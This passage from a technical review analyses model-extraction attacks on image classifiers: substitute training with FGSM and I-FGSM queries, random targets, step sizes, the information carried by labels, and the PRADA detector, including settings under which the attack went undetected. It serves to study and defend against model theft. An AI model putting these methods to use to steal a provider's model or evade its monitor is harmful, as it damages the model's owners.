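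On digits, the choice of method hardly affected fidelity, which was within a point of 96% in every row. Random targets raised targeted transferability by 4 to 5 points, whether the attacker took one step or several. Iteration without random targets lowered non-targeted transferability from 77.0% to 68.4%, which Juuti and colleagues do not explain. The table has no error ranges, but in their related test of I-FGSM examples on digits, the standard deviation was 7.1 points for non-targeted transferability and 2.3 for targeted. The 8.6-point fall is therefore only a little larger than ordinary variation between runs, and the differences of less than one point are too small to interpret.

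The methods differ more on traffic signs, and the results depend on how targeting and iteration are combined. Iterated random-target queries raised fidelity by 11 points and targeted transferability by 17 points over the baseline. Taking only one step toward the random class lowered fidelity by 13.5 points and left targeted transferability unchanged. Juuti and colleagues write that targeted methods increased both measures on this dataset, but their table supports this only for the iterated version. Non-targeted iteration raised fidelity by 5.6 points but lowered targeted transferability by 7.5. Random colour shifts, which use no gradient, gave higher fidelity than any of the four gradient-based methods.

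Non-targeted transferability on signs is no help in choosing between the methods, since all four reached 100%.

Targeted and non-targeted steps also differ in their schedules. With an expansion factor of 4, an attack on digits reaches 102,400 images in five rounds instead of ten, and an attack on signs takes four rounds instead of eight. The random-target substitutes were therefore retrained half as often, on larger batches of new queries, which may explain some of the difference between the two halves of the table. The comparison between one step and several avoids this problem because both versions have the same expansion factor.

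Training settings mattered at least as much as the queries. In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, Juuti and colleagues separate the gains from each, measured against the attack with Papernot's original settings. On digits, with the same kind of query, searching for better settings raised targeted transferability from 10.6% to 28.2%, and the best query method then added 4.7 points. On traffic signs, the search added 18.1 points and the best query method another 16.8.

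### Later comparisons

A fuller picture of how the four methods behave at different query budgets comes from Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. Their main subject is a monitor for suspicious queries, but they also ran the attacks on an undefended target for Fashion-MNIST, which returned class probabilities. They report the substitute's accuracy in percent:

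| Queries | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's attack | 80.86 | 79.65 | 82.61 | 81.53 | 83.92 | 84.66 |
| FGSM, non-targeted | 79.27 | 79.11 | 78.57 | 81.15 | 82.92 | 83.63 |
| I-FGSM, non-targeted | 80.93 | 81.72 | 82.90 | 84.07 | 84.35 | 86.19 |
| FGSM, random target | 79.74 | 79.08 | 80.69 | 78.15 | 78.72 | 82.87 |
| I-FGSM, random target | 82.61 | 82.80 | 84.55 | 85.20 | 84.63 | 87.34 |

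Iteration helped at every budget, by 1.4 to 4.3 points without random targets and by 2.9 to 7.1 points with them. Iterated random-target queries reached a higher accuracy with 20,000 queries than either one-step FGSM method did with 100,000. Random targets helped only with iteration, and the one-step random-target attack was worse than plain FGSM at four of the six budgets. This matches the fidelity results on traffic signs. However, accuracy in some rows falls by one to three points as the budget grows, so single differences of that size may be due to chance. The appendix that defines the attacks gives no perturbation sizes, so it is unclear whether all four used the same λ.

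The first row may also help show which sign works better. Pal and colleagues list Papernot's attack separately from non-targeted FGSM but give no update rule for it. If they followed the original formula, which steps toward the label the target assigned, then the table compares the two signs directly, and Papernot's attack was ahead at every budget, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. That would count against the idea that queries nearer the boundary are always better, but without the update rule it is only weak evidence.

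The advantage of Juuti and colleagues' random-target method over Papernot's older method nearly disappears on harder images. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) used both methods to attack targets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 50,000 queries each. When the targets returned only labels, fidelity was 34.9% for Papernot's method and 34.5% for the random-target method on CIFAR-10, and 8.9% and 8.3% on CIFAR-100. When the targets returned probabilities, the random-target method was ahead by 2.5 and 2.2 points. All the substitutes agreed with their targets less than half the time, although the attacker knew the target's architecture and training settings.

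Moshruba and Parsa (2026) made the most recent direct comparison, in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* They ran three of the attacks with 102,400 label-only queries from 10 seeds per class, and averaged three runs. The attack they call Papernot's uses the FGSM sign, as in Juuti and colleagues' formula. The table gives their results for ordinary convolutional targets, in percent.

| Dataset | Queries | λ | Fidelity | Targeted | Non-targeted |
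|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, non-targeted | 25.5/255 | 96.1 | 11.4 | 52.7 |
| MNIST | I-FGSM, non-targeted | 8/255 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| MNIST | I-FGSM, random target | 64/255 | 98.4 | 50.3 | 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, non-targeted | 25.5/255 | 77.5 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | I-FGSM, non-targeted | 8/255 | 78.7 | 24.3 | 73.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | I-FGSM, random target | 64/255 | 80.7 | 53.7 | 85.5 |
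| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, non-targeted | 25.5/255 | 24.4 | 2.3 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | I-FGSM, non-targeted | 8/255 | 22.6 | 2.8 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | I-FGSM, random target | 64/255 | 24.9 | 4.7 | 50.5 |

Iterated random-target queries performed best of the three on every measure and dataset. The largest gains were in targeted transferability, which roughly quadrupled on MNIST and nearly doubled on Fashion-MNIST. Random targets should help targeted transferability most, because it requires the substitute to learn which class lies beyond each boundary as well as where the boundary is.

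But the results are hard to attribute to the number of steps, because the best-performing method also had the largest λ (third column), eight times that of non-targeted I-FGSM. Non-targeted I-FGSM may have done poorly on digits because 8/255 is too small a change. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the weak transferability it found with DeepFool, a method that looks for very small changes that alter a classifier's answer. The schedules also differ. Moshruba and Parsa made nine random-target variants of each image added in the previous round, which uses up the budget in four rounds of new queries, compared with ten for the other two methods.

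Moshruba and Parsa's transferability figures are also hard to compare with those of other papers. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that report transferability and found that most use FGSM or PGD, but at different attack sizes, which can affect the score more than the stealing method does. Moshruba and Parsa adopted the attack size and 11 I-FGSM steps of Juuti and colleagues, but perturbed 1,000 test images instead of the seeds.

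Their paper is mainly about spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The versions they use convert each image into pulses at random, so the same query can get different labels. Against these networks, iterated random-target queries again gave the highest fidelity of the three methods on every dataset. On MNIST, non-targeted I-FGSM did better than one-step FGSM on all three measures. Its non-targeted transferability was 34.2%, compared with 24.5% for FGSM. The ranking of these two methods changed with the type of network attacked, although the λ values stayed the same.

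## What the label of a perturbed input teaches the substitute

An attacker can compute everything about a perturbed image except the target's label for it. If the substitute already predicts that label, the query adds little. Queries near the substitute's decision boundary are more useful because the substitute is more likely to be wrong there.

### Confirmation or correction

The two-feature substitute from the earlier sections assigns label A when its score z = 2x₁ − x₂ is positive and B when it is negative. Suppose the target has labelled (0.4, 0.7), where z = 0.1, as A. An FGSM step of 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0.8), where z = −0.2 and the substitute predicts B. Querying the target there tests whether its label also changes along this step. If the target returns B, its boundary crosses the line between the two points. If it returns A, the substitute has put its boundary too close to the first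 point, and retraining on the new label moves the boundary farther from it.

A change in the target's label is a successful transfer that happens during training, at the query step λ. The *flip rate* t is the share of boundary-crossing queries on which the target's label changes.

This explanation applies only to steps that cross the substitute's boundary. A short FGSM step may not reach the boundary, and a step with the sign in Papernot's original formula moves away from it. In both cases the substitute predicts that the label will stay the same and is usually right, so it should learn less from these queries. However, Papernot's attack outperformed one-step FGSM in Pal and colleagues' results, which may be evidence against this.

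### How many bits a label carries

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. Schmidl (2021), in *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning as a Proxy Measurement*, illustrates it with coins: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81. With two classes, the label of a boundary-crossing query is like a coin that comes up "changed" with probability t, and its entropy is

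H(t) = −t · log₂ t − (1 − t) · log₂(1 − t)

| Flip rate t | Bits per label | Bits from 1,000 labels, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.81 | 811 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.47 | 469 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.08 | 81 |

Queries that nearly always transfer therefore provide little information. At t = 0.99, about twelve labels carry as much information as one label at t = 0.5. Most of the information comes from the rarer outcome. At t = 0.9, a label that changes as predicted carries 0.15 bits, while one that fails to change carries 3.32 bits.

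The same formula gives a reason to prefer perturbed queries to ordinary ones. If the attacker cannot tell which natural images the substitute gets wrong, the label of a natural image carries 0.72 bits when fidelity is 80% and 0.24 bits when it is 96%. A query with an even chance of a flip carries 1 bit in either case, so its advantage should grow as the substitute improves. However, *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that in attacks on commercial image classifiers, the advantage of adversarial queries over random images shrank as the number of queries rose. This may be partly because the best substitutes had nearly reached the target's accuracy and had little room to improve.

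With more than two classes, a perturbed input's label can be informative even when it is certain to change, if the attacker cannot predict the new class. A label from ten equally likely classes carries 3.3 bits. But the MetaMind classifier labeled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s at an attack size of 0.25. Even if the remaining labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, each label would carry only 0.85 bits.

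Flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same entropy, but they affect the substitute very differently. At t = 0.1 the substitute is wrong about nine queries in ten. If it gives the new class a probability of 0.9 each time, its average log loss on the target's labels is 3.0 bits, of which only 0.47 is entropy. The other 2.5 bits come from the substitute's wrong estimate of the flip rate. An attacker who knew the true rate could correct some of that error without further queries by moving the substitute's boundary outward everywhere. The substitute can therefore learn quickly early in an attack even when few perturbed inputs transfer.

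### Why more bits need not mean more fidelity

Some of a label's entropy may be unrelated to the target's boundary. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) tested a defence in which the server draws a slightly different flat boundary for each query. The paper's attacks queried points so close to the boundary that the labels were almost random. Each label carried about 1 bit, but most of that entropy came from the server's random draw, and the attacks failed. A cruder method that queried random points in all directions and averaged the results succeeded.

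They also tried a server that flips each label with probability 0.4. Copying a classifier with 64 inputs then took 36,546 queries, compared with 900 without noise. A label this noisy can convey at most 1 − H(0.4) = 0.03 bits about the target, so an increase of at least 34 times is to be expected, and the observed increase was 41 times. (The two counts come from different algorithms, so the match is only rough.)

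Queries can also provide overlapping information. Two nearly identical queries may each provide 1 bit alone but hardly more than 1 bit together, which is the problem with the near-duplicates in the previous section.

A label may also be informative about a region that contains no test inputs. Suppose the target's boundary is a vertical line through the origin, and the substitute's boundary is the same line tilted by 20 degrees about the origin. The two models disagree only inside two wedges, which cover 11% of all directions. If every natural input lies within 60 degrees of the horizontal axis, fidelity is already 100%, and no query inside the wedges can raise it. Such queries may still improve transferability, because an adversarial example can land in a wedge. Chandrasekaran and colleagues similarly say that the *geometric error*, which their own attacks minimise, often has no direct correlation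 with the error on ordinary data. Geometric error is the distance between the weight vectors of the two boundaries after both are scaled to length one.

### Points on a flat boundary

Yu and colleagues justify boundary queries with geometry. Suppose the target and the substitute each separate two classes with a flat boundary, and each input has p values. If all the queries lie on the target's boundary, about p of them determine it exactly, just as two points determine a line. Doing the same with randomly placed queries would take far more of them.

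The argument is correct, but it does not describe their attack. The attacker has only the substitute's gradients, so the search ends near the substitute's boundary, which the attacker already knows. These points lie near the target's boundary only to the extent that the two boundaries already coincide. The argument also makes no use of the labels, since an attacker who knew that p points were on the target's boundary could reconstruct it without querying the target.

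The target's label shows which side of the target's boundary a query is on, but not how far it is from that boundary. The points (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8) lie on the boundary of the two-feature substitute. A target with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.03 labels both points A. So does a target with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.3, whose boundary is ten times as far from them.

The query counts don't fit the geometric explanation either. Yu and colleagues used images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so p is 150,528, but their attacks took only a few thousand queries. They retrained only the last layers of networks that already recognised images, which left far fewer unknowns. This prior training probably explains more of their success than the geometry does.

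Finding the distance to the decision boundary takes several labels. If the target labels the two ends of a line differently, the attacker can query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still differ, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the boundary's position to 1/1,024 of the original length. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, each midpoint has t = 0.5 and its label carries exactly 1 bit. FGSM queries with a fixed λ locate the boundary only to within one full step, because they do not halve the interval.

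### What active-learning theory adds

*Active learning* is the study of how to choose which inputs to have labelled. In query synthesis, a form of active learning, the learner can invent its own inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any such learner also works as an extraction attack with the same number of queries, because the attacker can run the learner and use the target model to label its inputs.

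This allows results about active learning to be applied to model stealing. To learn a flat boundary in d dimensions to within an error e, a learner that receives random inputs needs roughly d/e labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For some distributions, a learner that chooses its inputs needs roughly d · log(1/e) labels. The 900 queries for the classifier with 64 inputs gave a geometric error below 0.0001.

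Their attack on support vector machines with curved boundaries is closer to the FGSM case. It draws random points, queries only the one nearest to the current copy's boundary, and retrains the copy. It needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which searches for the target's boundary and uses queries at every step. So points near the copy's boundary can be good queries even though they may lie some way from the target's. However, the copies were about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate on three of the four datasets.

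The theory is only an analogy for deep networks and guarantees nothing about them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it is very complicated to analyse how one query to a deep network changes the set of models still possible. Even with simpler classifiers, active learning needs as many labels as random inputs do for some targets. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described current theory as insufficient for quantifying the limits of extraction.

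*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that if attackers can copy complex models with a handful of queries, their methods should also be excellent active learners, but the active-learning literature reports less impressive results. The paper concludes that the reported success of extraction is mostly due to the data attackers already hold. The MetaMind experiment only partly supports this. After six rounds, the substitute with MNIST seeds was 14 points more accurate than the one with trackpad seeds, but the rounds had added 56 points to the first and 48 to the second.

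### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

PGD raises the substitute's loss as far as its limit allows, and goes on doing so after the substitute's answer has changed. Other attacks look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool approximates the classifier by a flat boundary near the image, steps toward it, and repeats until the answer changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty based on

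g(x) = max( max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x)ₜ, −κ )

where Z(x)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and t is here the chosen wrong class. The penalty stops falling once class t leads by κ, so κ = 0 gives an image at the boundary and a larger κ gives one further inside. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) describes Carlini–Wagner as the more precise measure of the distance to the boundary and DeepFool as the cheaper one. For a thief, the difference is in computing time, since neither search needs the target.

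From (0.6, 0.5), DeepFool moves the two-feature example to (0.32, 0.64), on the boundary, and a tiny extra step crosses it. PGD with λ = 0.5 ends at (0.1, 1.0), where z = −0.8. Suppose the target's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + b, with b unknown. At the DeepFool point the target answers A if b is positive and B if it is negative, so even a small error in the substitute shows up. At the PGD point it answers A only if b exceeds 0.8. PGD queries can therefore expose large errors early in an attack, but once the substitute is roughly right their labels nearly always confirm it. (With λ = 0.1, PGD would stop at z = 0.4 and never cross.)

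Yu and colleagues say that Carlini–Wagner queries did better than PGD queries in their attacks because of this kind of control over confidence. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of that control, because the two methods also measure the size of a perturbation differently.

### A test on the teacher's own boundary

A cleaner test comes from *knowledge distillation*, where the owner of a large network (the teacher) uses its outputs to train a smaller one (the student). In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) moved training images toward another class and stopped as soon as the teacher's predicted class changed. They discarded images that entered a third class or did not cross the decision boundary within ten steps. They compared the remaining samples with other kinds of perturbed images on CIFAR-10, averaging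 results over ten runs.

| Extra training images | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.66% |
| Random noise added | 86.73% |
| DeepFool | 86.95% |
| FGSM | 87.06% |
| Stopped just past the teacher's boundary | 87.32% |

Random noise hardly helped, while FGSM added 0.4 points and the boundary samples added 0.66. This supports the explanation that both the gradient's direction and stopping at the boundary matter. DeepFool fits this explanation less well, since it also searches for the boundary but did slightly worse than FGSM. Heo and colleagues note that its steps become abnormally large where the gradient is small, which may move images too far. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so differences of about 0.1 points mean little.

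Distillation has two advantages over model stealing. The teacher's gradients are available, so the samples lie near the teacher's boundary, and the teacher returns probabilities, which give more information than the side of the boundary alone. But the student already had 50,000 training images, so it had less to gain from these samples. The benefit grew as Heo and colleagues cut the training set to as little as 20% of its size, so it might be larger for an attacker with few images. They measured accuracy rather than fidelity, but they also compared the smallest perturbations that crossed each network's boundary. Ordinary distillation mainly made these perturbations more similar in length between teacher and student, while the boundary samples made them more similar in both length and direction.

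### The target's answer or the true class

Training on perturbed images resembles *adversarial training*, a defence that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, but the labels differ. Suppose a small change to an image of a handwritten 3 makes the target classify it as an 8. In adversarial training, the altered image keeps its true label, 3, and the network learns to ignore the change. A thief instead trains the substitute on the target's label, 8, so the substitute learns to make the same mistake.

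In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) follow the first rule. They use DeepFool to estimate how far each unlabelled image is from the boundary, request labels for the closest ones, and give each altered copy the label of its original. This yields two training images per requested label and is reasonable when the aim is to learn the true classes. An attacker who did the same would save a query for each altered copy, but the copied label would add no information about the target and would be wrong wherever the target's label had changed.

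Training on the 8 can raise fidelity and lower accuracy, so the better rule depends on the thief's aim. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) treats adversarial noise as a set of "non-robust features", patterns that affect a network's answer but that small changes can disrupt, and uses this noise to extract more information from the target. If that reading is right, the copied mistakes reveal patterns the target relies on that natural images might not.

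### The cost of leaving natural inputs

After several rounds of perturbation, many queries no longer resemble anything in the test set. In the MetaMind attack, 63 of every 64 training images were altered versions after six rounds, so the substitute trained mostly on images of a kind not used to measure fidelity. If it cannot fit all the labels equally well, it may fit the altered images at the expense of natural ones. The noise queries that Papernot and colleagues tried without success are the extreme case of queries unlike the test set. Yu and colleagues also say that large perturbations "pollute" the training set.

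Choosing queries with uncertain labels helps an attacker only up to a point, because the boundary also runs through regions with no natural images, where labels can be as unpredictable as they are between two real digits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to construct a point near the boundary and then query the real example closest to it. This keeps the queries natural but requires a pool of real images, which an attacker with a hundred seeds does not have.

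## The size of the perturbation

The query step λ affects whether a query crosses the substitute's decision boundary, how far the query lies from any natural image and, over several rounds, how far the training set drifts from the seeds. If λ is too small, the attacker can usually guess the label in advance, and if it is too large, the attacker gets labels for images unlike those in the test set.

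### How far one step goes

When the substitute's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, a gradient-sign step changes the score by λ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 3 for the two-feature substitute z = 2x₁ − x₂. The score at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.7, so one FGSM step crosses the boundary if λ exceeds 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. A single step of 0.3 is therefore enough, but it takes three steps of 0.1. Each input has its own threshold, so more queries cross as λ grows. The rule is only approximate for deep networks, because their gradients change as the input moves.

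The largest change in any one pixel is λ at every resolution. The Euclidean length of the step, which is the straight-line distance between the old and new images as lists of numbers, also depends on how many numbers there are. If all d values move by λ, the length is

‖x_new − x‖ = √(d · λ²) = λ√d

| Images | d | Length at λ = 0.1 | Length at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
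| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 38.8 | 116.4 |

The greatest possible distance between two images is √d, the distance from all black to all white, so a step with λ = 0.1 covers a tenth of it in every row. The step of 38.8 therefore doesn't distort the large picture more visibly than the step of 2.8 distorts the digit.

The effect on a classifier can still grow with resolution, because the changes to individual pixels add up in the score. Papernot and colleagues note that an image with 3,072 values receives almost four times as much perturbation as one with 784, measured by the sum of the changes. The Euclidean length only roughly doubles. If the average weight were the same, a 224 × 224 colour image would need a λ 192 times smaller than a 784-value digit image for the same change in score. Real networks for large images probably have smaller weights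 per pixel, so the true factor is unknown, but there is no reason to expect one value of λ to suit every resolution.

### Clipping and drift

Clipping to the valid range shortens some steps. With λ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 stops at 1.00 instead of rising to 1.05, and another upward step leaves it there. A downward step then takes it to 0.90, so opposite steps no longer cancel once a pixel has reached the limit.

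Clipping matters most for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white already. If the gradient's sign is positive about as often as negative, clipping leaves about half the pixels in such an image unchanged. This shortens the step from λ√d to about λ√(d/2), or from 2.8 to 2.0 when λ = 0.1.

Measurements by Juuti and colleagues fit this estimate. They report the Euclidean length of digit perturbations of size 64/255 on inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1. That scale doubles every difference, so an unclipped step would have length 14.1 and a half-clipped one 9.9. They found 9.2 for FGSM and 10.3 for random changes of the same size.

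A pixel whose sign stays the same for k rounds moves by kλ. If the sign is random in each round, upward and downward steps partly cancel, and the typical distance is √k · λ. For a digit that moves in all six rounds at λ = 0.1, the total length of the perturbation before clipping is 16.8 with constant signs and 6.9 with random signs.

At λ = 0.3, four moves in the same direction are enough to take a pixel from black to white or from white to black. After six rounds of the doubling method, 22 of each seed's 64 versions have moved at least four times. Wherever the sign stayed the same, the pixel is either black in all 22 versions or white in all 22, so their labels are probably largely redundant.

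### Two studies of digits

The evidence on λ conflicts. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier they had trained themselves, changing λ from 0.1 moved the substitute's accuracy by at most 3%. Smaller steps made the substitute improve more slowly, and larger ones made its training less stable. But raising λ to 0.3 cut transferability from 22.35% to 10.82% at an attack size of ε = 0.25, and from 85.22% to 82.07% at ε = 0.5. The drop was much smaller at ε = 0.5, probably because a change of half the brightness range fools the target whichever substitute it comes from.

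Juuti and colleagues found instead that larger steps improved both fidelity and transferability on digits. They give no figures for this comparison, but two of their tables provide an estimate, reporting iterated random-target queries at λ = 25.5/255 and 64/255 respectively. With the larger step, fidelity rose from 96.7% to 97.9%, targeted transferability from 32.6% to 39.3%, and non-targeted transferability from 82.6% to 87.7%. Other settings may also have differed between the tables, so this comparison is only indicative.

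The two studies compared similar steps, and they share an attack size of about 0.25, but differ in much else:

| | Papernot and colleagues | Juuti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Query steps λ | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.25 |
| Direction | Toward the assigned class | Toward a random wrong class |
| Rounds | 6 | 5 |
| Queries | About 9,600 | 102,400 |
| Substitute's training | Short, fixed settings | Searched settings, dropout |
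| Scoring attack | FGSM | I-FGSM |
| Images perturbed for scoring | MNIST test images | The seeds |
| Non-targeted transferability with the larger λ | 11.5 points lower | 5.1 points higher |

(The 9,600 queries assume that the test of λ used the same 150 seeds as the other experiments in that part of the paper.)

### Why the results might differ

A difference in pixel scale is probably not the explanation, although it would be the simplest one. Papernot and colleagues used digits with values from 0 to 1, while Juuti and colleagues rescaled theirs to run from −1 to 1. If Juuti and colleagues had stated λ on the wider scale, their "large" step of 64/255 would be only 0.125 on the narrower one, close to Papernot's ordinary step. But they cannot have stated the attack size ε on the wider scale, because a perturbation of 64/255 would then be at most 7.0 long, and the ones they measured were between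 8.5 and 10.3. They write λ and ε in the same units, so λ was very probably on the 0-to-1 scale too. The baseline results are also similar: with λ = 0.1 and FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, the target misclassified 22.35% in one study and 24.4% in the other. This could be a coincidence, since the targets and the number of rounds differed.

Chance is harder to rule out, because Papernot and colleagues give a single figure for each setting and no measure of spread. In the FGSM test by Juuti and colleagues, results had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If Papernot's runs varied as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and a fall of 11.5 points would not be very unusual. The fall of about 3 points at ε = 0.5 is even weaker evidence.

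Step direction is the most plausible remaining explanation. From (0.6, 0.5), a step toward the assigned class raises the two-feature substitute's probability for class A from 0.67 to 0.73 when λ = 0.1 and to 0.83 when λ = 0.3. An FGSM step lowers it to 0.60 when λ = 0.1 and to 0.45 when λ = 0.3, which crosses the boundary. A larger λ therefore makes the label easier to predict when the step is toward the assigned class, as in Papernot's formula, and harder to predict when it is toward a wrong class. This would explain both results, but it remains a conjecture because neither study tried both directions at both sizes. It also does not explain why accuracy barely changed in Papernot's test, when less informative labels should have lowered it too.

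Drift may have made the difference larger. In Papernot's test, the average version of a seed had moved three times after six rounds, so at λ = 0.3 a pixel whose steps all had the same sign would have moved by 0.9. Juuti and colleagues added three new images for every old one, so the average version had moved 3.75 times after five rounds. If steps toward random classes point in unrelated directions, the typical change per pixel was only 0.25 × √3.75 = 0.48. Papernot and colleagues attributed some of the trouble to clipping even at λ = 0.1, so they tried alternating the sign of the step. But they did not measure how far their queries had drifted at either step size.

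How the substitute is trained also affects transferability. Juuti and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network relies less on any one unit. Transferability rose steeply after the seventh round only for their substitutes whose settings were chosen by search, and they report verifying that dropout was the cause. They suspect that the other substitutes, without dropout, overfitted the large set of synthetic images. Papernot's substitutes trained for five epochs per round in a neighbouring experiment, and possibly in this one. That may be too few to fit large-step queries. So there is evidence that dropout affects transferability, but no test of whether it changes the effect of λ.

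Finally, the studies scored transferability differently. On the same substitute, I-FGSM examples fooled the target more than twice as often as FGSM examples. I-FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, did worse than plain I-FGSM at non-targeted transferability (40.6% against 57.4%) but better at targeted transferability (17.0% against 12.2%). These figures compare attacks rather than values of λ, so they show only that the choice of scoring attack can affect measured transferability this much.

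The choice of images used for scoring may matter too. When Juuti and colleagues set λ to 64/255, the same size as their attack, the target had already labelled many images at exactly that distance from the seeds they scored with. The substitute may then have been scored on regions it had just learned, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large λ. Papernot's figures don't support a general rule that λ should match ε, since a λ of 0.3 transferred less well than 0.1 despite being closer to the ε of 0.25. However, Papernot's queries moved away from the boundary, so they wouldn't have covered the regions where adversarial examples lie at any λ.

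### Traffic signs and larger images

On traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues found that larger steps raised transferability but lowered fidelity. In the same comparison across tables, targeted transferability rose from 76.3% to 84.8% and fidelity fell from 50.8% to 47.6%. They concluded that an attacker should use a large λ for transferability and a smaller one for fidelity. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier but reported results only for λ = 0.1, so their results don't contradict this conclusion.

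Clipping may explain part of the difference between digits and signs. On digits, it removes about half of the squared length of the perturbation, so a step of 0.25 is only as long as an unclipped step of about 0.18. Photographs contain many mid-range pixels, which can move the full distance in either direction, so the same λ may take a photograph further from natural images than it takes a digit. Fidelity on digits also had little room to fall, because the task is easy to learn and there were thousands of queries around each seed. Juuti and colleagues did not test either explanation.

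Papernot's λ = 0.1 was also a different step size for signs than for digits. For signs, his team subtracted the mean from the pixel values and divided by their standard deviation, so λ = 0.1 was a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were a quarter of the brightness range, the step would be 0.025 of that range, or about six shades out of 256. Juuti's smaller step on the same dataset was about 26 shades.

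Some later experiments kept λ = 0.1 for other images. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used it for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 150 seeds and six rounds each time. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used it for MNIST, with 64,000 queries, and for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with 12,800. λ was fixed in these experiments, so they don't show whether 0.1 was a good choice for colour photographs.

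The second paper's results suggest that λ has a relatively small effect on digits. Its MNIST attack started from 2,000 seeds and produced a substitute with about 96% accuracy, while Papernot's best substitute in the architecture test had 150 seeds and reached 82.81%. The targets and query budgets also differed, but the 13-point gap is far larger than the 3% that Papernot and colleagues attribute to λ.

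The closest thing to a comparison on CIFAR-10 is the study by Moshruba and Parsa, whose three attacks used different values of λ, from 8/255 to 64/255. All three substitutes disagreed with the target on about three images in four, which suggests that no λ in this range would have made an attack with ten seeds per class succeed.

### Regular distances between queries

A fixed λ also makes an attack easier to detect. Juuti and colleagues built a detector called PRADA, which measures how far apart one client's queries are instead of examining each query on its own. It relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a box is close to normally distributed. They expected the distances between an honest client's images to be roughly normal too.

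For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest earlier query that the target put in the same class, and records the Euclidean distance between them. To save memory it keeps only some queries for later comparison, namely those whose distance exceeds the class's mean minus one standard deviation. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic

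W = (Σ aᵢ D₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)²

Here D₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, D̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ depend on how a normal sample of the same size would be spread out. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ that the provider sets.

An attacker's seeds are natural images at varying distances from one another. Each synthetic query that follows lies about λ√d from the image it was made from, or somewhat less after clipping. An honest client's distances would be spread smoothly, but on digits with λ = 0.1, many of the attacker's new distances cluster around 2.0, the length of the clipped step, and this spike lowers W.

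The table gives the number of queries the attacker had sent when the alarm went off. The random-target attack used I-FGSM with λ = 64/255.

| Target | Threshold δ | False alarms | Papernot's attack | Random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 140 |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 |
| Signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed |
| Signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed |
| Signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 |

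The counts include the seeds, 100 for digits and 430 for signs, so PRADA caught each of the attacks it detected within 40 synthetic queries. On signs, it missed the attack with the large step at all but the strictest of the three thresholds. An unclipped step of that size is 13.9 long on the 0-to-1 scale, and Juuti and colleagues explain that the resulting distances happened to fit the normal spread for natural sign photographs.

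Blocking a client at the first alarm would prevent most of the gain in targeted transferability, but the thief would already have a mediocre digit classifier. With their searched training settings, Juuti and colleagues reached 82.9% fidelity on digits from the 100 seeds alone, compared with 97.9% after 102,400 queries. Targeted transferability on digits rose from 6.5% with the seeds alone to 39.3% at the end of the attack, and on signs it rose from 16.9% to 84.8%. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead keep answering, but with its second or third most likely class, so that the substitute learns false boundaries.

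### False alarms

The strict threshold also causes some false alarms. To measure them, Juuti and colleagues simulated honest clients who each sent 6,000 images, split each client's queries into 120 groups of 50, and counted the groups that triggered at least one alarm. The share of clients who trigger a false alarm can be much higher than this per-group rate. If alarms were independent, a per-group rate of 0.1% would give an honest client an 11% chance of at least one false alarm over 6,000 queries, and a rate of 0.6% would give a 51% chance. Real alarms probably cluster among a few unusual clients, which would mean fewer clients are affected but some are flagged repeatedly.

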